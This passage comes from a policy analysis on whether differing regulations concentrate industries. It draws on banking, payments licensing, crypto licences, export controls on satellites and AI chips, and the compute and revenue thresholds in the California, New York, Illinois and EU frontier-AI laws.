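Compliance costs might explain part of the consolidation, because banking rules multiplied while the barriers were coming down. The Cato Institute (2019) cites a count of about 10,000 federal rules affecting lenders in 1970 and 40,000 just before the financial crisis. But removing a barrier can evidently consolidate banking even without modern regulation. The Council of Economic Advisers cites research by Carlson and Mitchener, who found a similarly dramatic fall in the number of single-office banks after California relaxed its branching limits in 1909, long before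 the rules multiplied.

### Why a barrier works differently from a cost

Large firms can usually pay the costs of expansion more easily than small firms can, but a barrier to expansion stops a firm no matter how much it is willing to spend. Such barriers do the most harm to the firms that would have gained the most from expanding.

Suppose a large bank could earn an extra $3 million a year by entering a neighbouring state, while a small bank could earn an extra $500,000. If entry is free, both will expand. If entry requires a licence that costs $1 million a year, only the large bank will expand. It can then take customers in both states, and it faces one less rival in the new one. If the state bans outside banks, neither will expand, and local banks will keep their customers.

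A licence that costs $4 million a year has the same effect as a ban, because the large bank also stays in its home market. Small firms are worst off when their largest competitors can afford to cross a border and they cannot. Raising the cost of crossing can therefore increase concentration at first and then reduce it, at least when concentration is measured across the whole country.

The effect of incompatible AI rules on concentration may therefore depend on how much they divide markets. Small differences may barely affect who sells where, and rules that close national markets could leave more developers in the world than a single open market would. The risk of concentration is greatest when markets remain open but are so expensive to enter that each additional one is worthwhile only for a developer that already has many customers.

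The comparison with banks fails because a frontier developer needs a much larger market. A bank could survive on the deposits of a single town, so dividing the country into small territories left room for thousands of them. A frontier developer can't recover its training costs from the customers of one American state. If all 50 states banned models from outside their borders, there would probably be no frontier developers rather than 50. Closing a market to outside models can preserve a frontier developer only if that market is large enough to fund one, as China's is.

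### Money transmitter licences

A payments start-up is more like an AI developer than a small-town bank is, because it can reach customers in every state as soon as it puts an app online. But a company that moves other people's money needs a licence in almost every state where it has customers. Only Montana has no general licensing requirement. The company must also register with the federal government, and this doesn't replace the state licences.

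The states have similar requirements, including background checks on managers, audited accounts, a minimum net worth and a surety bond (a guarantee that pays customers if the company fails to). Some of these duplicated duties cost more to repeat than others. Under a model law that CSBS published in 2021, a company needs a net worth of at least $100,000, and the same money can satisfy every state, but it also needs a separate bond of at least $100,000 for each state.

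If 49 states applied that minimum, a company would need $4.9 million of bonds to operate nationally. At an annual premium of 2 percent, the bonds would cost $98,000 a year. The model law caps each bond at $500,000, so the largest company would need at most five times as much cover as the smallest. The premiums would be a serious expense for a start-up with $1 million in revenue but a minor one for a company with $1 billion.

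The bonds may matter less than the wait for licences. A company with 40 licences still can't serve customers in the other nine states, and investors have to pay its staff in the meantime. An incumbent with all its licences can already sell everywhere.

Many start-ups avoid the problem by working through a bank, which doesn't need these licences, or as the agent of a company that already has them. This lets them launch much sooner, but they give up part of their revenue and depend on a partner that may later change its terms or compete with them. Customers may see many payment apps even though few companies are licensed to move the money.

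Something similar could happen in AI. Even if complying with many regimes is expensive for the company that trains a model, start-ups can still build products on a large developer's model. Many companies might then sell AI products while the number of frontier developers stays small. Counting start-ups would overstate the number of frontier developers, just as counting payment apps overstates the number of licensed transmitters.

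### New York's BitLicense

In June 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services added a separate licence, the BitLicense, for companies that store, exchange or transmit virtual currencies such as bitcoin. It applied to any company that served New Yorkers, wherever the company was based. It required a compliance officer, a cybersecurity programme, enough capital to satisfy the regulator, and written approval before any major change to a product.

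At least ten companies stopped serving New York customers that summer, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex and the currency-swapping service ShapeShift. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp estimated that applying cost it about $100,000, including lawyers and staff time. Circle received the first licence in September 2015, and Coinbase received one in January 2017. By 2020 the state had approved about two dozen companies, including some that held a trust charter instead of the licence.

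Companies that left New York could stay in business elsewhere. Kraken kept its customers outside the state and became one of the largest American exchanges. The licence therefore reduced the number of companies serving New Yorkers by more than it reduced the number in the country. These exchanges chose to stay out of New York, whereas banks under the old branching laws had stayed in their home states because other states shut them out.

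The cost of applying can't fully explain their choice, because $100,000 is little for a company that expects to do much business in one of the world's main financial centres. ShapeShift objected to the content of the rule, which required it to collect personal information about its users, something its service was designed to avoid. Others may have feared the continuing obligations or a long wait for approval. Bitcoin had also lost most of its value since late 2013, which made any single market less attractive.

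In 2020 New York introduced a conditional licence that let a newcomer operate in partnership with a company that already had approval. The first recipient was PayPal, an established company new to virtual currency, which worked with the licensed firm Paxos. Relief for entrants can go to incumbents from a neighbouring market, who often have the lawyers and partners to use it first.

### One crypto licence for the European Union

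The EU took the opposite approach with its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). Since December 2024, a crypto company with a licence from one member state has been able to serve all 27. The company has to meet the minimum capital requirement, which is €50,000 to €150,000 depending on the service, only once. Before MiCA, companies dealt with separate national regimes, many of which required little more than registration under anti-money-laundering law.

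By July 2025, about 40 companies had a MiCA licence to provide crypto services, while the old national registers had listed hundreds of companies in some countries alone. The count was early, because member states could let existing companies continue under national rules until July 2026.

Estonia shows how much of such a fall can come from stricter rules. In 2022, before MiCA existed, it tightened its own rules on capital and management. Nearly 400 companies gave up or lost their authorisation over the following year or so, and 100 were left in May 2023. Estonia achieved this by making its rules harder to meet, not by changing how far they differed from its neighbours'.

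A shorter register also doesn't prove that the market became more concentrated. Many of the Estonian companies had little real business in the country, so losing them would barely change a concentration index. Between them, the national registers counted a company once for each country where it had registered.

One demanding licence has therefore left fewer licensed companies than many lenient ones did, but this doesn't show whether many demanding licences would leave more. Suppose a licence costs €500,000. A company that needed a separate one in every EU country would pay €13.5 million, instead of €500,000 for a single licence valid everywhere. Under separate licences, many small companies might survive by serving only their home countries, where the cost of entry would protect them from foreign rivals, but fewer companies could afford to serve the whole EU than under a single licence.

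Separate national licences could thus preserve more firms in industries where a firm can survive on one country's customers. A frontier developer needs a much larger market, so it would probably gain more from a single licence, even a demanding one. MiCA is not a direct test of this because, like the GDPR, it made the rules stricter and more uniform at the same time.

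## Export compliance: standards, licences and approved buyers

The EU's crypto licence lets a company operate in 27 markets. Companies that export goods often have to meet each country's product standards separately. For sensitive goods such as satellites and AI chips, they may also need their own government's permission to sell abroad. Differing standards add fixed costs like those described earlier, but if the government refuses permission, the company can't sell in that market at all.

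### Restrictive standards and small exporters

Some of the best evidence on foreign standards comes from French customs records. In *Product standards and margins of trade*, Fontagné, Orefice and colleagues (2015) studied what French exporters did when a country outside the EU imposed a restrictive rule on food safety, animal health or plant health. To find rules that obstructed trade, they used complaints governments raised at the World Trade Organization.

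The working-paper version, by Fontagné, Orefice and colleagues (2013), covers 80 complaints that the EU raised between 1996 and 2005. When a product came under a rule the EU had complained about, French firms were about 2 percent less likely to export it to the country concerned, and the chance that an existing exporter would stop selling it there rose by about 2 percentage points. The median firm that kept exporting sold 22 percent less by value.

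Large exporters lost less, and the estimates imply that a firm with about ten times the median firm's total exports would have lost no sales. Fontagné and colleagues suggest that large firms can move resources from other markets to pay for compliance, then pick up customers from the exporters that leave.

The difference between large and small exporters is less certain than the average effect. A government may impose a rule because imports are already rising, so the researchers ran two further tests, one using complaints from countries outside the EU and one using complaints about similar products. In the first test, large firms no longer had a statistically significant advantage in either exit or export value.

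The study also can't separate strictness from divergence, because a new food rule abroad is usually both stricter than the old one and different from the EU's. It covers only French exporters, so it doesn't show whether local farmers took over the lost sales. If they did, the market may have ended up with more suppliers than before.

Repeated testing is closer to pure duplication. Fontagné and colleagues cite a study by Chen, Otsuki and Wilson of 619 firms in 17 developing countries, which found that foreign testing procedures reduced exports as a share of firms' sales by 19 percent.

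### What common standards do

In *No double standards*, Schmidt and Steingress (2022) found little sign that common standards bring back small firms that differing standards may have driven out of foreign markets. They built a database of more than a million standards, covering everything from screw threads to mobile phones, and recorded when standards bodies in different countries adopted the same one. Using data from 1995 to 2014, they then compared how trade between 26 countries changed after each adoption with changes in trade that the new standard did not affect.

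A common standard raised trade in the product by 0.59 percent on average. French customs records showed no significant change in the number of firms exporting. When Schmidt and Steingress divided French exporters into four groups by size, only the largest group's sales rose significantly, by 1.1 percent. An earlier version of the research, *No Double Standards* (2019), had reported that more firms began exporting, so the later finding of no significant change is not very secure.

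Their explanation is that a firm pays once to redesign its product, and a common standard lets it recover that cost in several countries. The firms with the most foreign sales gain the most. The middle two groups may also have gained, but their estimated increases of about 0.5 percent were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The second-largest group did gain when many countries adopted the same standard.

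These standards were mostly voluntary, so a small firm that couldn't afford to adopt one could carry on as before. Replacing several compulsory rules with a single one should help small firms more, because it removes costs they can't avoid. Even then, the strongest firms may benefit first. Both papers cite work by Reyes, who found that more American firms began exporting to the EU after it aligned its electronics standards with international ones, and that the increase came from highly productive firms.

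Common AI rules could work the same way. A developer that already sells in 20 countries would save money immediately, while one that sells only at home would save nothing until it expanded. Harmonisation may therefore do little to help small developers at first, even if divergent rules hurt them.

### How export licensing works

American exporters deal with two main licensing systems. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military goods and for many years also covered most satellites and their parts. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips.

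An exporter first has to classify its product by finding out which list it is on and whether it needs a licence for a particular country. BIS (2013) warned space companies that they were responsible for classification, and that violations could lead to fines, imprisonment or the loss of future licences. Classification is a fixed cost, because an engineer and a lawyer have to do the same work whether the company sells one unit or a thousand.

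The exporter then screens the buyer by checking its name against government lists and asking what the product is for and who will end up with it. It may also have to trace the buyer's owners. Under a rule that BIS issued in September 2025, an exporter that knew a company on one of these lists owned part of its foreign buyer, but couldn't find out how much, had to resolve the doubt before selling. One way to do so was to apply for a licence, according to *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls with New “50 Percent Rule”*. Screening costs grow with the number of customers, though the costs of software and training are largely fixed.

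If the sale needs a licence, the company has to apply and wait. An application for a $50,000 order can take as much work as one for a $50 million order, so the cost depends more on the number of deals than on their value. As with money transmitter licences, the wait is hardest on a start-up with no other income. After the sale, the company has to keep records in case the government investigates. Setting up the filing system is a fixed cost, and maintaining it costs somewhat more with each sale.

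Delays in export licensing can matter more than refusals. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) found that the government denied only about 1 percent of space companies' ITAR applications between 2003 and 2006. Yet the companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over the same period, mainly because of long processing times. They needed approval even to hold technical discussions with a foreign customer, and the average wait for it doubled to more than three months. The companies estimated their own losses and had good reason to exaggerate them, but a foreign buyer with another supplier would plausibly not wait three months to begin technical discussions.

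### What export controls cost space companies

The same assessment, led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, compared compliance costs for companies at different levels of the industry. BIS designed the survey, sent it to 274 companies and business units, and checked the 202 responses. The table gives the results for 2006, except for the average number of employees, which covers 2003 to 2006.

| Measure | Prime contractors | Subcontractors | Commodity suppliers |
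|---|---|---|---|
| Space employees per company | 2,002 | 718 | 182 |
| Export-control staff per company | 4.25 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Foreign sales per export-control employee | $16.6 million | $6.4 million | $1.3 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of foreign sales | 1.1% | 1.9% | 7.7% |

The commodity suppliers spent seven times as large a share of their foreign sales on compliance as the prime contractors did. The average prime contractor had 11 times as many employees as the average supplier but only 3.5 times as many export-control staff, so compliance costs rise with firm size, but less than proportionally.

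These groups differ in more than size. A prime contractor may sell one complete satellite for hundreds of millions of dollars, while a supplier sells many small parts to many customers, and each sale may need its own paperwork. The figures also combine the costs of both licensing systems. They are good evidence that licensing costs are a greater burden for small exporters, but they measure the burden of one country's strict rules, not the extra cost of complying with several countries' rules.

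In response, about a quarter of the prime contractors and commodity suppliers, and 30 percent of the subcontractors, had considered selling only to domestic customers. Among companies that changed their business, the prime contractors mostly put more resources into foreign sales, while the smaller companies were more likely to concentrate on the American market.

Industry groups drew stronger conclusions. The Space Foundation, which promotes the space industry, argued in a 2008 white paper that compliance costs were a barrier to entry for small firms. The trade magazine Satellite Today (2008) quoted officials who said that ITAR was holding back thousands of small suppliers while protecting larger ones. Neither source measured how many small companies had closed or never started.

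A later survey gives some reason for doubt. BIS's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) collected responses from 3,780 organisations, of which 995 had used the export control system. Those users included 519 small businesses, about 22 percent of the small businesses surveyed. BIS's companion report on small businesses (2014) did not include export controls among the five main threats to their survival, which were domestic competition, labour costs, cuts to government space programmes, healthcare and taxes. However, most of the small businesses didn't export controlled products, and some may have stayed out of foreign markets because of the controls.

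Large American companies lost business too. The US share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005, after Congress moved satellites to the stricter ITAR system in 1999. European manufacturers advertised products as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no American parts that would require a licence. European governments had also invested directly in their satellite makers, so ITAR was probably not the only cause, but it seems to have helped foreign competitors grow. One country's unusually strict rules can therefore burden its small companies most and still leave the world with more suppliers.

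### The AI Diffusion Framework

BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The framework required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to every country, with exceptions for favoured countries and buyers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Companies in the United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained largely barred from buying them. Most of the world, including India, Brazil and Poland, was in the middle group, where each country had a quota of total computing power equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. Small orders, up to about 1,700 of those chips per buyer each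 year, did not count toward the quota.

A company could avoid the country quota by becoming an approved buyer, which BIS calls a validated end user. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes two forms of approval. Universal approval was open only to companies headquartered in the United States or the allied countries, and let them build data centres across most of the world. National approval was also open to companies from the middle group, but it covered one country at a time and came with a separate limit for each company. Applicants had to meet demanding standards for cybersecurity, staff vetting and supply chains.

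Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that a company with universal approval had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. The framework also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, but developers that published their weights were exempt.

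The rules never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework and told BIS officials not to enforce it. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the framework as defunct. Nobody can therefore measure its effect on market shares, but its design shows how an approved-buyer list can favour large companies.

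### How approval can favour large companies

Even if applying for approval cost nothing, the percentage limit would favour large companies. A global cloud company with two million chips could put 7 percent of them, or 140,000, in one middle-group country, almost three times the country's whole quota. A company with 10,000 chips could put only 700 there, fewer than the small-order exemption already allowed, so the 7 percent allowance would be of no use to it.

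The effect on a local market could be large. Suppose a country has one approved global cloud company that wants 60,000 chips there and four unapproved local ones that want 20,000 each. Without approval, the local companies have to share the quota of 50,000, so each gets 12,500 (ignoring the exemption for small orders). If the global company serves the customers they have to turn away, its share of the country's chips rises from 43 to 64 percent, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index rises from about 2,650 to 4,450.

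None of this increase comes from compliance costs, so reducing them would not reverse it. National approval for the local companies could reverse it, if they met the security standards and received large enough limits. Meeting those standards would involve fixed costs, but the quota would protect the global company's position even if every applicant could afford any legal costs.

AI developers in such a country could still rent computing power from the approved company. But like payment start-ups that work under a partner's licence, they might depend on a competitor, since Google and Microsoft both run large cloud businesses and develop their own AI models.

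Approved-buyer schemes don't have to favour large firms. The Space Foundation proposed one to help American exporters, who would notify the State Department of sales to approved foreign buyers instead of applying for a licence each time. A small supplier would benefit from its customer's approval without needing its own. Who gains depends on whether approval saves work for every seller or gives a few buyers access to scarce goods.

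### American AI export rules in late 2026

The current American rules no longer give most countries a quota. In January 2026, BIS (2026) relaxed its policy on sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and equivalent or less advanced chips. It now considers licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that American customers have enough supply and that the Chinese buyer has adequate security.

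The most advanced chips remain under tighter control. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer is outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the earlier rules had left a gap.

A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. Chinese developers had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import. Cloud companies now have a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which adds to their screening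 costs.

The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. But sales in those five countries to qualifying companies with American headquarters don't need a licence if the exporter reports them.

This exclusion depends on nationality rather than size, so it is open to a small American start-up but not to a large Malaysian cloud company. In practice it most benefits companies that can afford to build data centres in Southeast Asia or Brazil, most obviously the largest American cloud companies. A local competitor with the same chips, customers and security has to apply for a licence and wait.

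The November rule affects chip designers in a similar way. A factory has to presume that certain advanced chips are subject to export controls unless their designer is on an approved or authorised list. The rule leaves factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A new designer with a harmless product may therefore find it harder to get its chips made than an established company already on the list.

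Model weights are less tightly controlled than chips. The government has not enforced the Diffusion Framework's licence requirement since May 2025, and the November rule covers chip access, design and manufacture. The government can still restrict particular models, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026. Such orders are harder for a frontier developer to plan for than a general licensing rule, because early compliance work cannot guarantee access to foreign customers.

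### When exclusion is the purpose

Export controls are questionable evidence that incompatible rules concentrate AI development, because governments adopt them to exclude some companies. BIS (2026) says the November rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. If a Chinese developer loses access to American chips and its customers move to an American rival, the rule has done roughly what the government wanted, so it would be misleading to count that shift as an unintended effect of complicated regulation.

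The objection is weaker for companies that the government isn't trying to stop. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers needs a licence because other buyers in Malaysia might divert their chips. BIS might reduce that risk with less harm to competition if it approved every operator that passed the same security checks, wherever the operator was based. BIS may have reason to doubt this, since it can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one.

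Some of the advantage for American companies also seems deliberate. In the Diffusion Framework, BIS cites a law that treats American technological leadership as part of national security. The requirement to keep 75 percent of computing power in the United States and allied countries protected that leadership by limiting how much could move elsewhere. It also suited companies that already had most of their data centres in those countries.

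Export controls show that a government can shift market share directly by deciding who may buy. They are poor evidence that ordinary differences between AI safety laws would have the same effect, because a developer can usually meet those laws by spending more, while a company that can't get American components may turn to domestic suppliers. European satellite makers did this under ITAR, and Chinese AI developers have increasingly done it under the chip controls.

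## Exemptions, thresholds and recognition of other regimes' rules

A developer can usually comply with several different safety laws if it has the money. Lawmakers who want small developers to survive can exempt them from the most expensive duties or accept work that those developers have already done for another government.

### The dispute over the patchwork

Venture investors and start-up groups argue that a patchwork of state laws favours incumbents. When California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that start-ups lack the resources to deal with 50 separate regimes. Engine, a start-up advocacy group, had already made the same argument about privacy law in *Privacy Patchwork Problem* (2023), estimating that each additional state law costs a start-up roughly $15,000 to $60,000. At that rate, 50 laws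 would cost at most $3 million, which could ruin an app company but would hardly matter to a frontier developer.

The investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to how many companies a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would cover. In October 2026 he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. In November he added that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His objection does not concern divergence between states, since a single federal law creates none.

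The sponsors of the state laws answer that small firms are mostly exempt. SB 53's stated aim is to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A supporter of the Illinois law told the Daily Herald that the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" escape accountability.

Both sides have interests to protect. Legislators would rather not admit that their law hurts local start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many small companies but doesn't speak only for them. It also owns part of OpenAI, and it helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules.

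The large developers have lobbied for different things. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) argues that both states "inappropriately focus on large developers" and overlook risky models from small ones. CCIA's members include Google, Meta and Amazon. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, so the arrangement would have required almost nothing new of it.

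Anthropic supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a computing threshold one-tenth of California's. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes its co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Politico obtained the company's confidential draft bill in October, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Sacks thought the draft covered too many companies, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, refused to treat its terms as a basis for compromise.

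If compliance costs helped incumbents as much as the investors say, more large developers might support regulation, as Philip Morris did when it backed tobacco rules that its smaller rivals opposed. Anthropic arguably has, but the trade group CCIA fought the state bills. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53's author raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped audits planned for 2030 "to address opposition concerns". Such opposition is only weak evidence against the investors' claim, because a company may oppose a cost even if it would hurt its rivals more.

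### Which developers the thresholds cover

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", however capable the model is. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". Most of the expensive duties apply only to this second group.

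The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which makes its developer subject to the Act's frontier duties regardless of revenue. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

The table applies these rules to three invented companies. The newcomer has raised $2 billion from investors but has few customers. The adapter sells legal software built on another company's model, which it has trained further on court documents.

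| | Giant | Newcomer | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 10²³, on top of another company's 10²⁶ |
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $30 million | $50 million |
| California | All duties | Short model report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | None |
| New York | All duties, including registration | Short model report, incident reports | None |
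| Illinois | All duties, including registration and audit | Short model report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Probably none |
| EU | All frontier duties | All frontier duties | No frontier duties |

The newcomer could write its model report in an afternoon, because the report has to give little more than a release date, a contact, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses and restrictions. The newcomer also may not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework, risk summaries or an auditor. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that California's civil penalties apply only to large developers. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 has the same limit in its penalty section.

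The state exemptions therefore spare this newcomer nearly all the cost of differences between the three states' rules. They don't change its duties in Europe, where it has the same basic duties as the giant. The AI Act's maximum fine for model makers is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a fine could exceed half the newcomer's annual revenue.

Whether the adapter counts as a frontier developer in Illinois depends on how the state's definition is read. California's definition covers a company only if that company itself uses, or intends to use, the required computing power. Illinois leaves out that phrase. Both states count the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in later training. Someone could therefore argue that in Illinois the adapter has trained a frontier model by adding 0.1 percent to the computing power used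 to train an existing one. Illinois probably didn't intend that, but a small company might still pay a lawyer to confirm it.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, an adapter generally counts as the maker of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The adapter here uses a thousandth. CCIA complains that California's law doesn't make clear whether the original developer remains responsible after someone else substantially changes its model. If the original developer does remain responsible, it may restrict what adapters can do, so the law could affect the adapter even though it doesn't apply to it.

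Revenue is a rough measure of ability to pay. The newcomer has $2 billion in the bank and could easily afford a safety framework. A shipping company with $600 million in revenue and thin profits would count as large if it trained a single frontier model. The affiliate rule stops a large company from avoiding the threshold by putting its model in a subsidiary with no sales. But the rule covers only companies under common control, so a start-up can usually take a minority investment from a large company and keep its exemption.

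New York also exempts universities when they do academic research, but California does not. A university that trained a frontier model could therefore have duties in California but not in New York, though few universities could afford to train one.

### How the laws count computing power

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article about ways for laboratories to slow down together. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run.

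That detail settles the main legal question, because all three states add later training to the original run. Most of the models are therefore not "frontier models" under any of the three laws. If Anthropic had reported only the first stage, the full count might have put many of them over the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models and Opus 5.5 exceeded the threshold and that several earlier Opus models did not.

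Anthropic is still a large frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but its duties concern that model. If a model below the threshold causes an incident, California encourages but doesn't require the developer to report it. McCandlish says one incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, fell outside the rules for this reason.

It remains unclear whether some computation counts toward the thresholds. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write training material for it. The AI Act's recitals include the generation of such synthetic data, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The state laws mention the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", so a developer could plausibly count only 9 × 10²⁵. The New York bill that passed in June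 2025 also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, but the amended law uses California's definition.

Anthropic's figures also weaken Sacks's case. He put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10²⁵. That may be right for the very largest models, but if others at or near the frontier used fewer than 10²⁶, they are less than ten times over the threshold. A law could also adopt the lower threshold and keep the $500 million revenue test, which would leave most start-ups exempt from the expensive duties.

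The computing threshold doesn't reliably favour small firms. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. An inexperienced newcomer might need 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to match a Claude model that took 8 × 10²⁵, and it would have to file reports on its model while Anthropic would not. The reports are cheap, so the disadvantage is minor, but it is the opposite of what lawmakers intended.

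A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in mid-2026, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That forecast may be too high if developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. The threshold could then miss some of the most capable models while covering mediocre ones from companies with excess computing power.

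California has told its technology department to recommend updated definitions by January 2027, and *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, treats the choice of companies to cover as still open. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. With a threshold based on computing power, developers can generally tell in advance because they plan their training runs, but outsiders have difficulty checking because laboratories keep the numbers secret from competitors.

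### Whether firms stay small to avoid the rules

An exemption can discourage growth if a company loses it all at once. The best-known evidence comes from France, where for many years a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many with just under 50 employees and unusually few with 50 or slightly more.

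They compared this pattern with the smooth distribution of firm sizes they would expect without the rules. In their model, more productive managers run larger firms, but some who would otherwise employ 55 people stop at 49. From the size of the cluster and the gap, they estimated that the rules cost the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The loss to the economy was 3.4 percent of GDP if wages couldn't fully adjust, and 1.3 percent if they could.

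Some firms in the cluster may have under-reported their staff. Later research by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues found a much smaller cluster in payroll records than in the staff numbers that firms declared. Firms that under-reported would still have been avoiding the rules, but with less damage to productivity than the model implies.

AI developers have less reason to stop growing at $500 million in revenue. If being classed as large costs a developer $10 million a year and it keeps half of each extra dollar it earns, it would need $20 million in extra sales to cover the cost. Only a developer that expected to finish the year between $500 million and $520 million would do better by staying below the threshold. A start-up hoping to compete at the frontier is more likely to pass through that range in a few weeks.

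The computing threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer can stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of models just below 10²⁶ would suggest avoidance, like the cluster of French firms with 49 employees, but outsiders can't look for one without the developers' figures. Anthropic's models are poor evidence of avoidance, because the company has asked for a threshold that would cover more of them.

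Lawmakers can make crossing a threshold less abrupt by giving firms time before new obligations apply. In 2019 France changed several of its rules so that they apply only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five years in a row. Illinois gives a new large developer 90 days to hire an auditor. A longer delay would help a company that crosses the threshold during one exceptional year, but a frontier developer could release several generations of models in five years, before the rules applied to it.

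### When small developers are dangerous

An exempt developer could still train a model capable of causing a catastrophe. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. CCIA makes the same argument, although its largest members would benefit if their small rivals had to comply too.

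The objection has become stronger as training has become more efficient. A model's danger depends on what it can do, which isn't necessarily related to its developer's sales. McCandlish argues that regulators should consider a model's capabilities and how much it speeds up AI research, as well as the size of a single training run. But someone has to test a model's capabilities before anyone knows whether the rules apply. If the developer pays for the tests, qualifying for the exemption may cost a small firm nearly as much as compliance.

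In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed another solution, basing duties on how much a company spends on AI research and development. A threshold of $1 billion a year would probably cover the newcomer with $2 billion in the bank and exempt the adapter. It would still not cover a small team that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

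The state laws partly address the problem by requiring incident reports from every developer above 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. It is sensible to extend this duty to small firms because reporting costs little unless something goes wrong. However, the reports arrive after the harm, and small developers below the threshold don't have to file them.

### Mutual recognition, shared audits and a federal rule

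Exemptions reduce the cost of both strict rules and differing rules. Mutual recognition reduces only the cost of differing rules, because one regime accepts compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own. In its broadest form, it lets a company that follows its home government's rules sell everywhere. The EU's highest court came close to this for goods in 1979, when it ruled that a French liqueur lawfully sold in France could generally be sold in Germany, despite falling below Germany's minimum alcohol content.

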